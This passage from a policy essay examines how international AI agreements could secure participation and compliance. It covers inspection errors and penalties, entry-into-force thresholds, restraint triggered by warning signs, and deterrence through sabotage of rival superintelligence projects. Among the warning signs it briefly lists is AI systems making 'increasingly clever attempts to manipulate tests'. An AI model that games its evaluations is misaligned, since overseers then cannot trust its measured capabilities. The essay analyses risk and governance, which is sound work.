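| 50% | 5% | 44 | 200 |
| 50% | 20% | 67 | 50 |
| 90% | 20% | 29 | 50 |

In the first row, any penalty between 44 and 200 works. In the second, inspectors wrongly punish one honest member in five, and no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to stop cheats would also keep honest states from joining. In the third, catching more cheats solves the problem without a heavier penalty. Reducing false accusations would encourage states both to join and to comply.

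Members of an AI agreement could often misjudge whether others are complying, because forbidden and permitted training runs can look alike and a government might refuse to reveal the secret intelligence behind an accusation. Penalties also favour powerful members. The United States and China could punish a small country, but the only realistic penalties either of them faces are losing trade or side payments and having the other resume the race.

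### Joining at the same time

A government may be willing to accept limits if its rivals do, but afraid to go first. A treaty can deal with this by taking effect only when enough of the right states have joined. Signing early then carries little risk, because the limits don't apply until the others are bound too. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only once it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered.

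Negotiators would need to choose carefully the condition for an AI treaty to take effect. If the treaty required members to hold 80 per cent of world computing capacity between them, the United States and the European Union could meet that condition without China, according to rough shares given in The Korea Times. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify would be safer, but it would give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, required 44 named states to ratify it, and three decades later it had still not taken effect because several of them had not ratified. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group could adopt safety rules first and extend them to everyone later.

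These clauses help with participation only. Once the treaty takes effect, a member has the same temptation to cheat as before.

Wagman would make the restraint itself conditional. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, members would slow or pause specified kinds of development. This is easier to accept than an immediate halt because governments postpone most of the sacrifice. But the warning could come too late, and the leading state would have a strong reason to deny seeing one.

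### Sabotage and force

Even without a treaty, states could also deter each other from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI has its project sabotaged by rivals. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this deterrence largely exists already, and want states to make it more stable by clarifying how a conflict would escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities.

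Sabotage favours the state that is behind, because it can destroy a rival's lead more easily than it can catch up. It also requires less trust than a treaty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may be unable to see a rival's progress reliably. A government that attacks too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and one that waits too long may find that the system is already finished. Developers could also spread a project across many sites or move it underground. A nuclear attack is much easier to recognise than a training run that has come too close to superintelligence, which weakens the reply defenders of the idea can make, that nuclear deterrence has survived plenty of ambiguity.

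Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would first restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment and materials used to make them, then impose economic sanctions and visa bans, and finally, if necessary, disrupt superintelligence projects directly. Scher and colleagues believe a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

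That seems plausible for a country with few chips and no powerful allies. But attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country such as Russia or India could lead to the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Members might also have to decide whether to attack because someone had exceeded computing limits that Scher and colleagues call guesses. Countries outside the Executive Council could reasonably suspect the two leaders of using safety as an excuse to protect their dominance. And if one of the leaders cheated, the other could do little except leave, apply trade pressure or risk a war.

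Unlike unilateral sabotage, a treaty would at least give states shared rules about what is forbidden, and inspections that could clear up a false alarm before anyone attacked. Someone who believes that a single project could kill everyone may still think the threat of force is worth its dangers, while someone who puts that risk at 0.1 per cent will probably find the threat reckless.

### What fear can still do

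Governments would have to spend money and give up some secrecy to create most of these incentives, and fear could persuade them to do it. Aarne and Petrie think anything like their system is unlikely unless major governments become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues point out that governments that don't expect AI to take over could still support a halt because of other dangers, such as war, misuse or mass unemployment.

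Fear of catastrophe also means that other incentives can be weaker. Suppose, in the rough calculation based on Aarne and Petrie's model, that a state values victory at twice the existing balance of power and would have a 75 per cent chance of winning if it cheated. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating gains it 0.35 times the value of the existing balance, so lost trade, lost payments and other penalties would have to outweigh that gain. At a 20 per cent risk, the gain falls to 0.20, so the penalties could be smaller.

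Timing may be the hardest part, because if governments become frightened only when superintelligence seems a few months away, they won't have years to develop reliable verification. Harack and colleagues recommend steps that governments could take before they agree on the danger, such as tracking AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and building AI data centres away from secret military facilities so that foreign inspectors could one day enter.
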